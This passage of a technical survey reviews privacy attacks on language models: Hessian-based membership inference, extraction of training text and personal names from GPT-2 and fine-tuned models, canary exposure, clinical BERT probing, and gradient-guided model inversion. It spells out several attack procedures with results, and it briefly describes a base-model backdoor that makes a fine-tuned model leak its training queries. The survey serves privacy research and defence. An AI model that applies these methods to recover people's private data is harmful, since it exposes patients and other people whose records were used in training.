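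A black-box attacker with the right threshold for each record could still match these decisions, because each gradient points along a single parameter. A threshold on the loss is not enough for a record with a gradient of (1, 1). If the minimum without the record is at (0, 0), the minimum with it is at (−0.001, −0.1). Models at (−0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1) both reduce the record's loss by about 0.1, so they get the same score under the 2019 theory. But the second model is almost exactly at the minimum with the record, while the first is closer to the minimum without it. Under Suri and colleagues' theory, the second model is evidence that the record is a member and the first is evidence that it is not.

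The theories differ here because they describe the random variation in the weights differently. In the 2019 distribution, the weights vary more in flat directions than in steep ones. According to Suri and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent makes them vary about equally in all directions, so a shift along a flat direction is more revealing.

### Tests of the Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned the score into the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) and tested it on very small models. For Purchase-100, a network with 32 hidden neurons sorts shopping records into 100 categories. For MNIST-Odd, a logistic regression predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd, and for FashionMNIST, a network with six hidden neurons classifies types of clothing. The researchers trained 128 models per task, each on a random half of the data.

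The main comparison was with LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021. LiRA trains many reference models, half with a given record and half without it, and compares the target model's output on that record with the outputs of the two groups.

| Task | Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Loss | 0.531 | 0.97% | 0.00% |
| Purchase-100 | LiRA | 0.644 | 4.70% | 0.98% |
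| Purchase-100 | IHA | 0.703 | 13.69% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | Loss | 0.500 | 0.97% | 0.09% |
| MNIST-Odd | LiRA | 0.568 | 2.77% | 0.63% |
| MNIST-Odd | IHA | 0.542 | 2.61% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | Loss | 0.507 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| FashionMNIST | LiRA | 0.578 | 2.98% | 0.63% |
| FashionMNIST | IHA | 0.594 | 4.06% | 0.89% |

IHA won clearly on the shopping records and narrowly on clothing, but lost on digits, even though the researchers chose that task because it best fits their assumptions. An older white-box attack that also uses the Hessian did no better than the loss on any task.

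IHA uses all the other training records to compute G, an advantage that LiRA lacks. To check whether this explained the result, Suri and colleagues gave black-box attacks the same knowledge by training 100 reference models for each tested record on everything except that record. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the better of these attacks had an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for IHA. The comparison is not conclusive, because LiRA evidently made poor use of the extra knowledge. Its AUC was 0.767 in its usual form and only 0.633 when adapted. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far the best possible white-box attack exceeds the best possible black-box one.

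IHA nevertheless requires knowledge of the other records. When the attacker knew only 90% of them, the share of members IHA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 19.1% to 4.2%. When the attacker knew 20%, IHA's AUC was 0.577, slightly below the loss attack's 0.589 on the same data.

An experiment that removed parts of the score shows why. The length of H⁻¹g alone identified 1.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, no better than guessing. Adding the term that compares its direction with the other records' average gradient raised this to 17.6%, and adding the loss raised it to 20.0%.

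IHA is also sensitive to a setting called damping. Real Hessians have eigenvalues (the curvatures in their main directions) close to zero, and dividing by these makes the inverse extremely large, so the researchers add a constant, usually 0.2, to every eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example, this would raise the curvature of 0.1 to 0.3 and cut the squared length from 100 to 11. On a four-layer network, at a false-positive rate of 1%, IHA identified 1.1% of members with a constant of 0.2 and 13.1% with a constant of 0.5, while LiRA identified 25.2%.

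### The cost at BERT's size

The shopping model has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. Suri and colleagues needed 43 minutes to compute and invert it, plus 0.16 seconds per record. LiRA needed 192 minutes to train its reference models.

*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) estimates that inverting the Hessian of a model with m parameters requires storing about m² numbers and performing about m³ operations. BERT has 110 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up 48 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

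The iterative conjugate gradient method avoids storing the matrix, and it preserved IHA's accuracy on the small models. But it took 85 seconds per record even on the shopping model, or almost ten days for 10,000 records. Each iteration also requires passes through the training data, which are far slower for BERT.

Later work has not closed this gap. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, ran IHA on fine-tuned image transformers in which only the last layer had been trained, so the Hessian covered at most about 77,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday photographs, IHA performed close to random guessing. On PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, it did better than LiRA when the training set was large. With 16,384 images in each of the two classes, it identified a median of 5% of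 members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for LiRA, though its results varied widely between runs. They judged that IHA takes too much computation to run against large numbers of target models.

*ImpMIA* avoids the Hessian by relying on a theory that a classifier trained until it gets every training example right ends up with weights that are a weighted sum of gradients from those examples. The attack solves for each candidate's coefficient in that sum and flags candidates with large coefficients as likely training examples. It worked on image classifiers, but the theory does not carry over directly to language models, which never predict every token of their training text correctly.

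Researchers already use approximate Hessians to trace a large language model's output to the training texts that influenced it, including on a model with 50 billion parameters (*Better Hessians Matter*, 2025). A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each weight matrix separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two small matrices. For one of BERT's 768 × 3,072 matrices, this means storing about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion. In *Under the Influence* (2026), K-FAC was the most consistent of three ways of finding relevant training texts, and a method that ignores the Hessian was the weakest. This suggests that curvature is informative in language models too, but ranking texts known to be in the training data is easier than deciding whether a text was there. IHA needs both the length and the direction of H⁻¹g to be accurate.

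### What the theory implies for fine-tuned transformers

Neither theorem describes a model like those in the 2021 clinical-notes study. Jagannatha and colleagues fine-tuned for only four epochs, and BERT's loss on new patients was still falling slowly, so the weights had probably not reached a stationary state. Developers usually fine-tune transformers with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, whereas Suri and colleagues analyse plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The 2019 distribution does not depend on where training starts, but fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually stays close to them.

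The assumption that one record hardly changes the Hessian is plausible for an ordinary note among a million, but Suri and colleagues expect it to fail for outliers. Outliers include patients with rare conditions, whom a hospital has most reason to protect. Losses also vary far more between clinical notes than the formula for the jitter allows.

A hospital therefore can't rely on the 2019 theorem to conclude that publishing its model's weights is no riskier than publishing its losses. The 2024 theorem shows that weights can carry extra information, but it doesn't estimate how much for a fine-tuned BERT or GPT-2. It also suggests a reason why gradient norms have performed poorly, since they discard the gradient's direction, which accounted for most of IHA's success. Attention weights appear in neither optimal score, so neither theorem gives a reason to expect them to beat a calibrated loss.

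Whether the weights help also depends on who holds them. A hospital auditing its own model has every training note and could use an attack like IHA if the computation became practical. The evidence from the small models suggests that an outsider who downloads the model and has few of the notes would do no better with IHA than with the loss.

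## Recovering sensitive strings from model outputs

A membership attack, even one that uses the Hessian, can only test whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data. An outsider who has none of a hospital's notes can instead try extraction, which means getting the model to generate them. The attacker collects many texts from the model, then ranks them with a membership score.

### Extracting web text from GPT-2

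Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) developed the procedure in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using the largest GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, without fine-tuning. They sampled 200,000 texts of 256 tokens and looked at those with the lowest loss. Some occur thousands of times on the web, such as a standard software licence, but many others were not memorised. GPT-2 sometimes repeats a phrase such as "I love you" over and over, and these texts get a low loss because the repetitions are easy to predict.

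The researchers then improved both stages. To get more varied texts, they started the model with five to ten tokens from a random web page, or made its first 20 token choices more random than usual. They then ranked the texts by how low the model's loss was relative to another measure of difficulty, such as the text's compressed size or its loss under a smaller GPT-2. This is a form of calibration, with the smaller model serving as the base model.

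The researchers combined three ways of sampling text from GPT-2 with six ways of ranking it. They searched the web for 100 highly ranked texts from each of the 18 combinations, and GPT-2's developers compared the texts with the training data. Of the 1,800 texts, 604 contained memorised text. When the researchers prompted GPT-2 with the openings of web pages, ranking by the loss alone found 39 memorised texts in 100, and comparing the loss with the text's compressed size found 67. With ordinary sampling, the figures were 9 and 59.

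The ranking method also affected the kind of text recovered. Ranking by compressed size mostly found common text, such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string, while ranking by comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13. Sixteen of the memorised texts contained the contact details of private individuals. Some strings came from a single document, although GPT-2 had hardly overfitted, with a loss only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text.

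### Continuations from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning trains a model several times on a small set of texts, which makes those texts much easier to extract. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,000 texts from the Pile for one to four epochs. For each of 500 texts, the attacker gave the model a 50-token passage, collected 20 continuations and used FLoRa, the ratio of fine-tuned to base loss, to pick the one most likely to be in the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often that continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

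| Model | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-7B-Chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

Extraction needs much stronger memorisation than membership inference does. After one epoch, FLoRa identified more than 90% of members on models like these, but the attacker could recover less than 1% of the continuations. Partly correct text leaks earlier than the table shows. After two epochs, the continuation that the attacker kept from Llama-7B matched the real one at 39.6% of positions on average.

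The first stage is the main limit on this attack. After three epochs, Llama-7B gave 69.6% of the real continuations a probability above 5%. A continuation with a probability of exactly 5% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples. The attack recovered 60.2% of the real continuations, so FLoRa must usually have picked the real one when the model produced it.

An outsider rarely knows 50 tokens of a private record, so Wang and colleagues also considered openings as short as two tokens. They calculated how likely each model was to produce the right continuation, without running the whole attack. With these short openings, the share of texts whose next 50 tokens had a probability above 10% under Llama-7B was zero after one epoch, 7.2% after two and 44.8% after three. With a 50-token opening, the shares were 0.6%, 13.4% and 68.6%. An attacker who draws 20 samples has at least an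 88% chance of generating any given one of these continuations.

The first two tokens of a text do much to identify it among 1,000 varied texts from the Pile, but they may reveal less in a hospital's clinical notes, thousands of which may open with the same heading. The attack would then need the patient's name to appear near the start of the note.

In some settings, the attacker needs no knowledge of the text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack on a chat model that starts with only the markers that open a user's turn, which are the same in every conversation in the fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack by the publisher of a base model, who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that survives someone else's fine-tuning and makes the model reveal the new training queries. The attack recovered up to 94.9%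 of the queries from a 32-billion-parameter model, assuming that the attacker knows the opening words of the queries and how many queries start with each.

The models in the table are all much larger than GPT-2's smallest version, and 1,000 texts is a very small training set. Jagannatha and colleagues fine-tuned on 57,000 hospital admissions at a learning rate five times lower. *Generation-Distillation for Efficient Natural Language Understanding in Low-Data Settings* (2020) gives an early sign that GPT-2 behaves similarly on small datasets. It fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on such datasets, one with 1,400 examples, to write synthetic training texts, and stopped after one epoch because longer training produced samples with significant memorisation.

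### Names from fine-tuned GPT-2

The most detailed figures for fine-tuned GPT-2 are for the recovery of personal details rather than whole passages. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on European Court of Human Rights cases, emails from the energy company Enron, and reviews of health-care providers. They ended each run when the model's predictions on new text stopped improving.

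The simplest attacker knows nothing about the fine-tuning data. It samples 15,000 texts of 256 tokens from an empty prompt and uses an automatic tagger to pick out personal details such as names. Some of these, like "Barack Obama", could also come from the public GPT-2, so the researchers discarded every detail that appeared in 50,000 texts sampled from that model. In the table, "found" is the share of the personal details in the fine-tuning data that the attack recovered, and "correct" is the share of the attacker's list that came from the fine-tuning data.

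| Fine-tuning texts | Small: found | Small: correct | Medium: found | Medium: correct | Large: found | Large: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 9.4% | 24.9% | 13.0% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 29.6% |
| Emails | 6.3% | 33.9% | 6.6% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| Health-care reviews | 11.3% | 13.9% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |

Between one in seven and one in three of the details on the attacker's list were real. The share fell as the list grew. On the court cases, half of the details were real after 500,000 sampled tokens, but only 30% were after four million. Details that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, but some that occurred only once also leaked.

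A membership score would do little to filter this list. When Lukas and colleagues scored the generated texts for memorisation, the scores were close to zero because the model had put real names into new sentences. The sentence around a name is probably invented, but the name can still do harm. If the model was fine-tuned on cancer patients' notes, for example, a name in its output suggests that the person has cancer.

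A better-informed attacker holds a redacted sentence, such as "In May 2022, [blank] had chemotherapy", and wants the missing name. Earlier attacks gave GPT-2 the words before the gap and let it continue. Lukas and colleagues also used the words after it:

1. Fill any other gaps in the sentence with a public masked model.
2. Sample 64 continuations of the words before the gap and collect the names in them.
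3. Put each name into the gap and calculate the loss on the whole sentence.
4. Choose the name with the lowest loss.

| Fine-tuning texts | Small: words before the gap | Small: whole sentence | XL: words before the gap | XL: whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Emails | 0.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Health-care reviews | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

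The highest share was 18.3%, for GPT-2 Large on the court cases. The figures for the older attack are reproducible. In *DMRL* (2025), that attack recovered 0.73% of details from GPT-2 Small and 4.34% from GPT-2 XL on the court cases.

As with whole passages, the main difficulty was getting the model to produce the right candidate. On the emails, when the right name was among the candidates, the attack chose it about 70% of the time. Lukas and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who has a list of 100 possible names that includes the right one. Using GPT-2 Large, this attacker picked the right name 70% of the time on the court cases, 51% on the emails and 28% on the reviews, compared with 1% for guessing. These figures exclude cases that the public GPT-2 got right, so general knowledge does not explain them.

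A bigger model with fewer samples gave a weaker result. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the Enron emails through OpenAI's public service and generated 1,800 texts. It recovered 256 personal details, or 4.06% of those in the data, but only 2.45% of the candidate details it extracted were correct.

### Canaries and exposure

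With real data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a string or could have guessed it. A developer can avoid the problem by planting a canary, a made-up secret, in the training data and measuring how easily an attacker could find it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network of an older type on the text. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits, the network completed the number. To measure memorisation, they compared a canary with all the other strings of the same form that they might have planted instead. The canary's rank is its position when an attacker sorts these strings from most to least likely. The measure they derived from the rank is called exposure:

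exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

A six-digit number has a million possible values, so its exposure is at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. If the real number ranks first, it has this maximum exposure and the attacker's first guess is right. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits, and if it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

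In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted six-digit canaries in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker knew the 125 tokens before each canary and ranked all million possible numbers by the model's loss. The average exposure was only 3.1 bits, which corresponds to a rank of about 117,000.

The raw loss ranks the numbers badly because some numbers are common everywhere. Any model that has read much text prefers 123456 to 418463. Suppose that 418463 is the canary and that the attacker also has a reference model that never saw it:

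| Number | Probability under the attacked model | Probability under the reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 418463 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 25 |

The attacked model still assigns the string 123456 a probability 20 times that of the canary. But training multiplied the canary's probability by 25 and left that of 123456 unchanged, so ranking strings by this ratio puts the canary first. For the comparison, Tramèr and colleagues used the average log-probability from several reference models trained on parts of the same Wikipedia text without the canaries. Using two reference models raised the average exposure to 7.1 bits, and using more raised it to 7.4. The share of canaries an attacker could find within 100 guesses rose from 0.1% to 10%. For a fine-tuned model, the public base model could serve as the reference.

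An attacker who can also add text to the training data can recover a secret in fewer guesses. Tramèr and colleagues inserted the passage before the secret another 64 times, each time followed by a string of zeros. The model then predicted zeros after that passage and gave all other numbers very low probabilities, so the secret's single appearance stood out more. They also chose a passage that the model predicted poorly. With both changes, the average exposure was 11.4 bits, and the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230.

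Researchers still use exposure to test fine-tuning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted canaries in the fine-tuning data of four models that process both images and text. When the training inputs hid the secret code, the median exposure reached its maximum of 14.29 bits once the model had seen each canary 4 to 16 times. Exposure measures the risk from an attacker who knows the format of the secret and usually the text before it, so a high value does not mean the model would reveal the secret to an ordinary user.

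### Why BERT is harder to extract from

GPT-2 can generate text from an empty prompt, but BERT only fills in masked tokens, so an attacker has to build text by filling masks one at a time. One way is to start with a sequence of tokens, mask one at random, let BERT replace it, and repeat many times. Another is to add a mask to the end of a prompt, fill it, and add the next. BERT was not trained to generate text in either way, and its output is less coherent than GPT-2's.

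A name or diagnosis often takes up several tokens, so the attacker must choose how many masks to use without knowing how long the answer is. Scores for answers of different lengths are also hard to compare, because BERT does not assign a proper probability to a sequence of several tokens.

BERT has an advantage for the attacker because it was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which is the same task as recovering a name from a redacted sentence. Lukas and colleagues had to imitate this ability in GPT-2. They still consider GPT-2 the greater threat, because services that use GPT-2 typically return predicted words, while those that use BERT often return only a category.

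### Patient names in a clinical BERT

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested whether an attacker could recover patients' diagnoses from BERT. They took the MIMIC-III notes, which were published without patients' names, gave each patient a random name based on US census data, and inserted it where the original had been. The notes mentioned 27,906 of the 46,520 patients by name, and those patients had 1.2 million notes. The researchers then continued BERT's masked-language-model training on these notes.

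They also made two easier versions. In the first, the patient's name came before every sentence in the notes. In the second, the training text contained only made-up sentences stating that a named patient had a certain condition. They took the answers from the diagnosis codes in each patient's record and, separately, from the conditions that a software tool found in the notes.

**Filling in the blank.** The attacker gives the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with", followed by masks, and scores each possible condition by how well it fits. The table gives the AUC, averaged over patients, and the share of each patient's ten highest-scoring conditions that the patient had. The first row is a baseline that scores each condition by how common it is among the patients, without using the model.

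| Source of the scores | AUC: codes | Top ten correct: codes | AUC: conditions in notes | Top ten correct: conditions in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common each condition is | 0.926 | 13.4% | 0.933 | 24.1% |
| BERT base | 0.614 | 5.6% | 0.529 | 10.9% |
| BERT large | 0.654 | 6.3% | 0.667 | 10.8% |
| BERT base, name before every sentence | 0.616 | 5.7% | 0.541 | 11.2% |
| BERT base, made-up sentences only | 0.614 | 5.0% | 0.784 | 16.0% |

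The models did better than chance but far worse than ranking conditions by how common they are, which gives the same answer for every patient. The gap remained for conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, where the model trained on made-up sentences had an AUC of 0.570, against 0.794 for the frequency ranking.

An attacker with the weights can probe BERT's hidden states as well as its predictions. Lehman and colleagues gave BERT sentences that paired a patient's name with a condition and took the final hidden state of the [CLS] token at the start of each sentence. They then trained a small neural network on these hidden states to predict whether the patient had the condition, using 5,000 patients whose conditions were known.

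The AUC for diagnosis codes was 0.917 with the patient's name and 0.932 without it. The original BERT, which had never seen the notes, also reached 0.917 without the name. The network had evidently learned from its labelled examples which conditions are common. When the researchers trained a separate network for each condition, so that frequency could not help, the AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.58.

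The researchers also tested whether BERT's hidden states for a patient's name were more similar to those for the patient's own conditions than to those for other conditions. The name was slightly less similar to the patient's own conditions. With an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, the name was slightly more similar to the patient's own conditions when names came before every sentence.

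A simpler goal is to find out whether a name appeared in the notes. A classifier using the hidden states of the BERT trained on the notes had an AUC of 0.508, compared with 0.498 for the original BERT. Testing how well the model predicted a last name from a first name gave an AUC of 0.503. Only the model trained on made-up sentences did much better, at 0.733.

The researchers generated 500,000 texts from each model by repeatedly replacing masked tokens, then ranked the names in those texts by how much better the clinical model predicted them than the original BERT did. Of the 100 highest-ranked names, 16 belonged to patients mentioned in the notes. This is no evidence of memorisation, because 34 of the top 100 were patients' names when the texts came from the original BERT. When the clinical model was trained on notes with names before every sentence, the figure was 84.

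One result was less clearly negative. When text generated by the clinical model contained a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the original BERT. Lehman and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised these pairs or had only learned which conditions were common in the hospital. The model trained with names before every sentence, which should have linked names and conditions more strongly, scored only 4.2%. The software that detected names also mistook words such as "young" and "date" for names.

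These experiments do not prove that a clinical BERT is safe. Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's last name, and other hospitals may use names more often. Except in the generation test, the attacks did not correct scores with the base model, a step that greatly improved membership inference. With it, Mireshghallah and colleagues detected members of ClinicalBERT's training data, so an attacker can learn that BERT was trained on a passage even when an attacker who has only the name cannot get the diagnosis. Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to be cautious and to consider releasing only models trained on notes without identifying details.

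### Named entities in BERT classifiers

Companies more often fine-tune BERT to classify texts. Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, fine-tuned it to sort 6,000 Enron emails into seven categories and 344,215 blog posts into 39 topics. They then replaced the part of the network that predicted the category with BERT's original word-predicting part. They describe their attack as black-box, but this replacement requires access to the model's weights.

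The attacks generated 20,000 texts of up to 256 tokens from each model, using prompts taken from random web text or from emails and blog posts outside the training set. They then searched the texts for exact matches with named entities in the training data, such as people, organisations, places and amounts of money. The best attack found 9.3% of the 27,017 entities in the emails and 6.2% of the 473,870 in the blog posts. Random web text worked better as a prompt than text from the same source as the training data.

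Before fine-tuning, BERT had not seen the emails or blog posts, yet it produced more of the entities in the emails than any fine-tuned model did. On the blog posts, the fully fine-tuned model beat it by 0.5 percentage points with web prompts and 2.4 points with prompts from other blog posts. The differences were also small for people's names that did not occur in BERT's original training text. Of those in the emails, the original BERT produced 4.1%, the fully fine-tuned model 2.3% and a model fine-tuned only in its last layer 4.3%. On the blogs, the figures were 3.4%, 4.1% and 2.9%. Most matches were therefore probably coincidences, in which BERT combined common pieces of words into a real name.

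Diera and colleagues suggest that BERT resists extraction because it is smaller than models like GPT-2, or because it was trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing text. Size is unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-2 Small has about as many parameters as BERT, and Lukas and colleagues recovered 6% to 11% of the personal details in its fine-tuning data, excluding any that the public model also produced.

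The classification task probably matters as well. Sorting emails into categories never requires BERT to predict their words, and the word-predicting part that the researchers put back had no training on the emails. Their result is therefore reassuring about BERT classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about BERT models fine-tuned to fill gaps in hospital notes, like those of Jagannatha and colleagues.

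## Recovering sensitive strings with the model's weights

Diera and colleagues recovered little from BERT classifiers by making them generate text. Model inversion searches for the text that a classifier labels with the most confidence, without changing the classifier. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) identifies the class scores that models like BERT return as the signal for such attacks. An attacker with the weights can also use gradients to guide the search.

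### How a classifier leaks text

Suppose a bank fine-tunes BERT to sort customer messages by topic, and one training message is "my pin code is 4821", labelled "account access". Each training step on this message raises the probability of that label for these exact words. If the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.97 with 4821 and 0.95 with any other code, an attacker who knows the rest of the message can recover the code from the topic probabilities alone, by trying every code and keeping the one that gives the label the highest probability.

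There is often no such difference. If the words "my pin code is" already bring the label's probability close to 1, training gains almost nothing from the digits. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, had this problem when they fine-tuned BERT to sort 10,000 Reddit posts into 100 forums. They had planted a canary of ten random words 100 times in the rarest forum, and the first seven to nine words alone made the model confident of the label. They therefore gave each of the other 99 forums one text with the same opening and a different ending, so that only the last words pointed to the rarest forum.

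The attacker knew the opening and the forum, tried every whole word in BERT's vocabulary and ranked them by the probability of the label. The right last word was among the 100 best guesses in nine of ten runs, compared with a 0.6% chance for random guessing. The attack found the last two words in three runs and the last three in none. It found the last word in only one of ten runs without the added texts, and in one of ten when the canary appeared 10 times instead of 100. This attack needs only class probabilities, so it is a black-box baseline for attacks that use the weights.

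### Searching with gradients

Trying every possibility becomes impractical as the secret gets longer. Four unknown digits have 10,000 combinations, but ten have 10 billion. Gradients let an attacker adjust all the unknown positions at once. Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, used gradients to attack a model that identifies what a user wants from a spoken command. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network than BERT.

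The attacker needs the weights, the opening of the sentence, its label, the number of missing words and a short list of candidates, such as the ten digits. The attack then works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a score at each unknown position.
2. Convert the scores at each position into shares that add up to one, and feed the model a blend of the candidates' word vectors in those shares.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed, and use the gradient of the loss to change the scores so that the model becomes more confident of the label.
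4. Sharpen the shares slightly and repeat, for 250 rounds.
5. Read off the highest-scoring candidate at each position.

The attack has to blend the candidates because a gradient describes small changes, and a digit can't change gradually from "3" to "7". A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the attack blends them. If three digits have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at the starting temperature of 0.1. By the last round, the temperature is about 0.047 and the shares are 88%, 11% and 1%, which is close to choosing one digit. When Parikh and colleagues instead let the word vectors move freely and picked the nearest real word at the end, the attack did about as well as random guessing.

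| Secret | Recovered when planted once | Best recovery | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10% | 50% (1,000 copies) | 0.01% |
| Four-digit number after "call" | 10% | 30% (10 copies) | 0.01% |
| Four colours out of twelve | 33% | 40% (10 copies) | 0.005% |

Each figure comes from about ten trials, so 10% means one success, and the best recovery is the highest rate found across tests with different numbers of copies. Luck still cannot explain the results, because ten random guesses at four-digit PINs have only a 0.1% chance of even one success, and the attack also recovered a ten-digit PIN in one trial of ten.

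The weights probably revealed nothing extra about a four-digit PIN. An attacker who sees the model's probabilities could compute the loss for all 10,000 codes and choose the code with the lowest, which is the result the gradient search is meant to approximate. Parikh and colleagues compared their attack only with random guessing and the simpler gradient search. For short secrets, the gradient may reduce the number of queries without revealing more than the outputs do.

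The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero when the researchers trained the model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or stopped training early. Developers normally fine-tune BERT with dropout, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the risk for BERT.

### Steering GPT-2 towards the training texts

*Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) attacks fine-tuned classifiers built on BERT and on TinyBERT, a smaller version with four layers. The attacker has the classifier's weights and a large collection of similar public text, but no part of any private record. The attacker takes common phrases from the public text as openings and fine-tunes GPT-2 on the same text. GPT-2 continues each opening while the attacker repeatedly adjusts GPT-2's hidden state to make the target classifier more confident of a chosen label.

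The experiments used two datasets, one of short texts labelled by emotion and one of Yelp reviews. In each, 20% of the texts were private, and the attacker used the other 80% as public text. The table shows the percentage of words in the private texts that each method recovered, excluding very common words such as "the".

| Method | Emotion: TinyBERT | Emotion: BERT | Yelp: TinyBERT | Yelp: BERT |
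|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting word vectors, without GPT-2 | 27.5% | 34.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-2 alone, without the classifier | 61.2% | 59.4% | 74.5% | 73.2% |
| Text Revealer | 67.4% | 67.8% | 83.2% | 84.3% |

The 84% recovery rate is less alarming than it sounds because it counts individual words, and GPT-2 recovered 73% of them with no access to the classifier. Restaurant reviews share much of their vocabulary. In one example that Zhang and colleagues give as a success, the private text describes feeling blessed, amazed and excited, and the generated text describes feeling blessed and grateful for an amazing new life. The generated text matches the mood of the private one but would not identify its writer.

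Access to the classifier added 6 to 11 percentage points, but this gain may not come from memorised text, because a classifier trained on other people's reviews would also steer GPT-2 towards words typical of one-star reviews. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with such a classifier.

They also conclude that BERT memorises more than TinyBERT because its recovery rates are higher. Under their attack, the rates differed by 0.4 points on the emotion texts and 1.1 on the reviews. The two runs of GPT-2 alone, which used neither classifier, differed by 1.8 and 1.3 points, so the comparison gives no reliable evidence about the effect of model size.

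### Letting a masked model propose the words

A BERT classifier's own layers can also be used to generate candidate words. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) reattached BERT's original word-prediction head to a fine-tuned classifier, as Diera and colleagues had done. They masked one word of a canary, collected the model's predictions for it, and ranked them by their loss on the intact classifier.

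Filtering out implausible words improved recovery, but the filter did not need the fine-tuned weights. In one test, the sentence "My social security number is 1974" was planted 100 times among 10,000 Yelp reviews. Ranking all 22,413 candidate words by the classifier's loss put the correct number 281st on average. It rose to 158th when the fine-tuned layers proposed the candidates and to 169th when public BERT did. Across the 14 canaries, the two sources of candidates gave similar results.

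These experiments used artificial sentences, or canaries, often planted many times. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code*, it is uncertain how well canary recovery predicts the risk to other training records. Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024) tested real data in *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*. They attacked models that extract information from scanned receipts and forms, mainly LayoutLM, which resembles BERT but also uses each word's position on the page.

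The attacker has a document with one field blanked out, such as a company's name, and knows how many tokens are missing. For each token in turn, a masked model trained on similar public documents generates 128 candidates, and the attacker combines its predictions with the target model's losses to choose one. Dentan and colleagues call this a white-box attack because it needs so many queries, but it uses no gradients, so anyone who could obtain the losses could carry it out.

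In the most successful of 112 scenarios, the attack recovered 4.1% of fields exactly, compared with 0.77% for the public masked model alone. When the attacker kept only the 5% of guesses that looked most reliable, up to nine of 40 were correct, compared with one of 40 for the public model. Memorisation did not require long training. Six of the 40 most confident guesses were right for a model that extracts fields from receipts, even though its training stopped after four epochs, when validation loss was lowest.

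Plain BERT leaked less than LayoutLM on the receipts. Averaged over four measures of similarity to the real field, the attack improved on the public model by 15% for BERT and 25% for LayoutLM. The attack stopped working when the attacker's masked model was trained on a different kind of document.

Several newer inversion attacks recover the text someone is currently feeding into a model, rather than its training text. *DeepInvert* (2026) trains a copy of BERT or RoBERTa to turn deliberately scrambled representations back into words. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs ten-token inputs from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2, and *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) concerns rebuilding a sentence from a single vector. These attacks matter to a hospital that sends hidden states to an outside service, but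 they do not help someone who has only downloaded the hospital's model, because the file contains weights and no hidden states of the training notes.

### Ranking generated text with gradients

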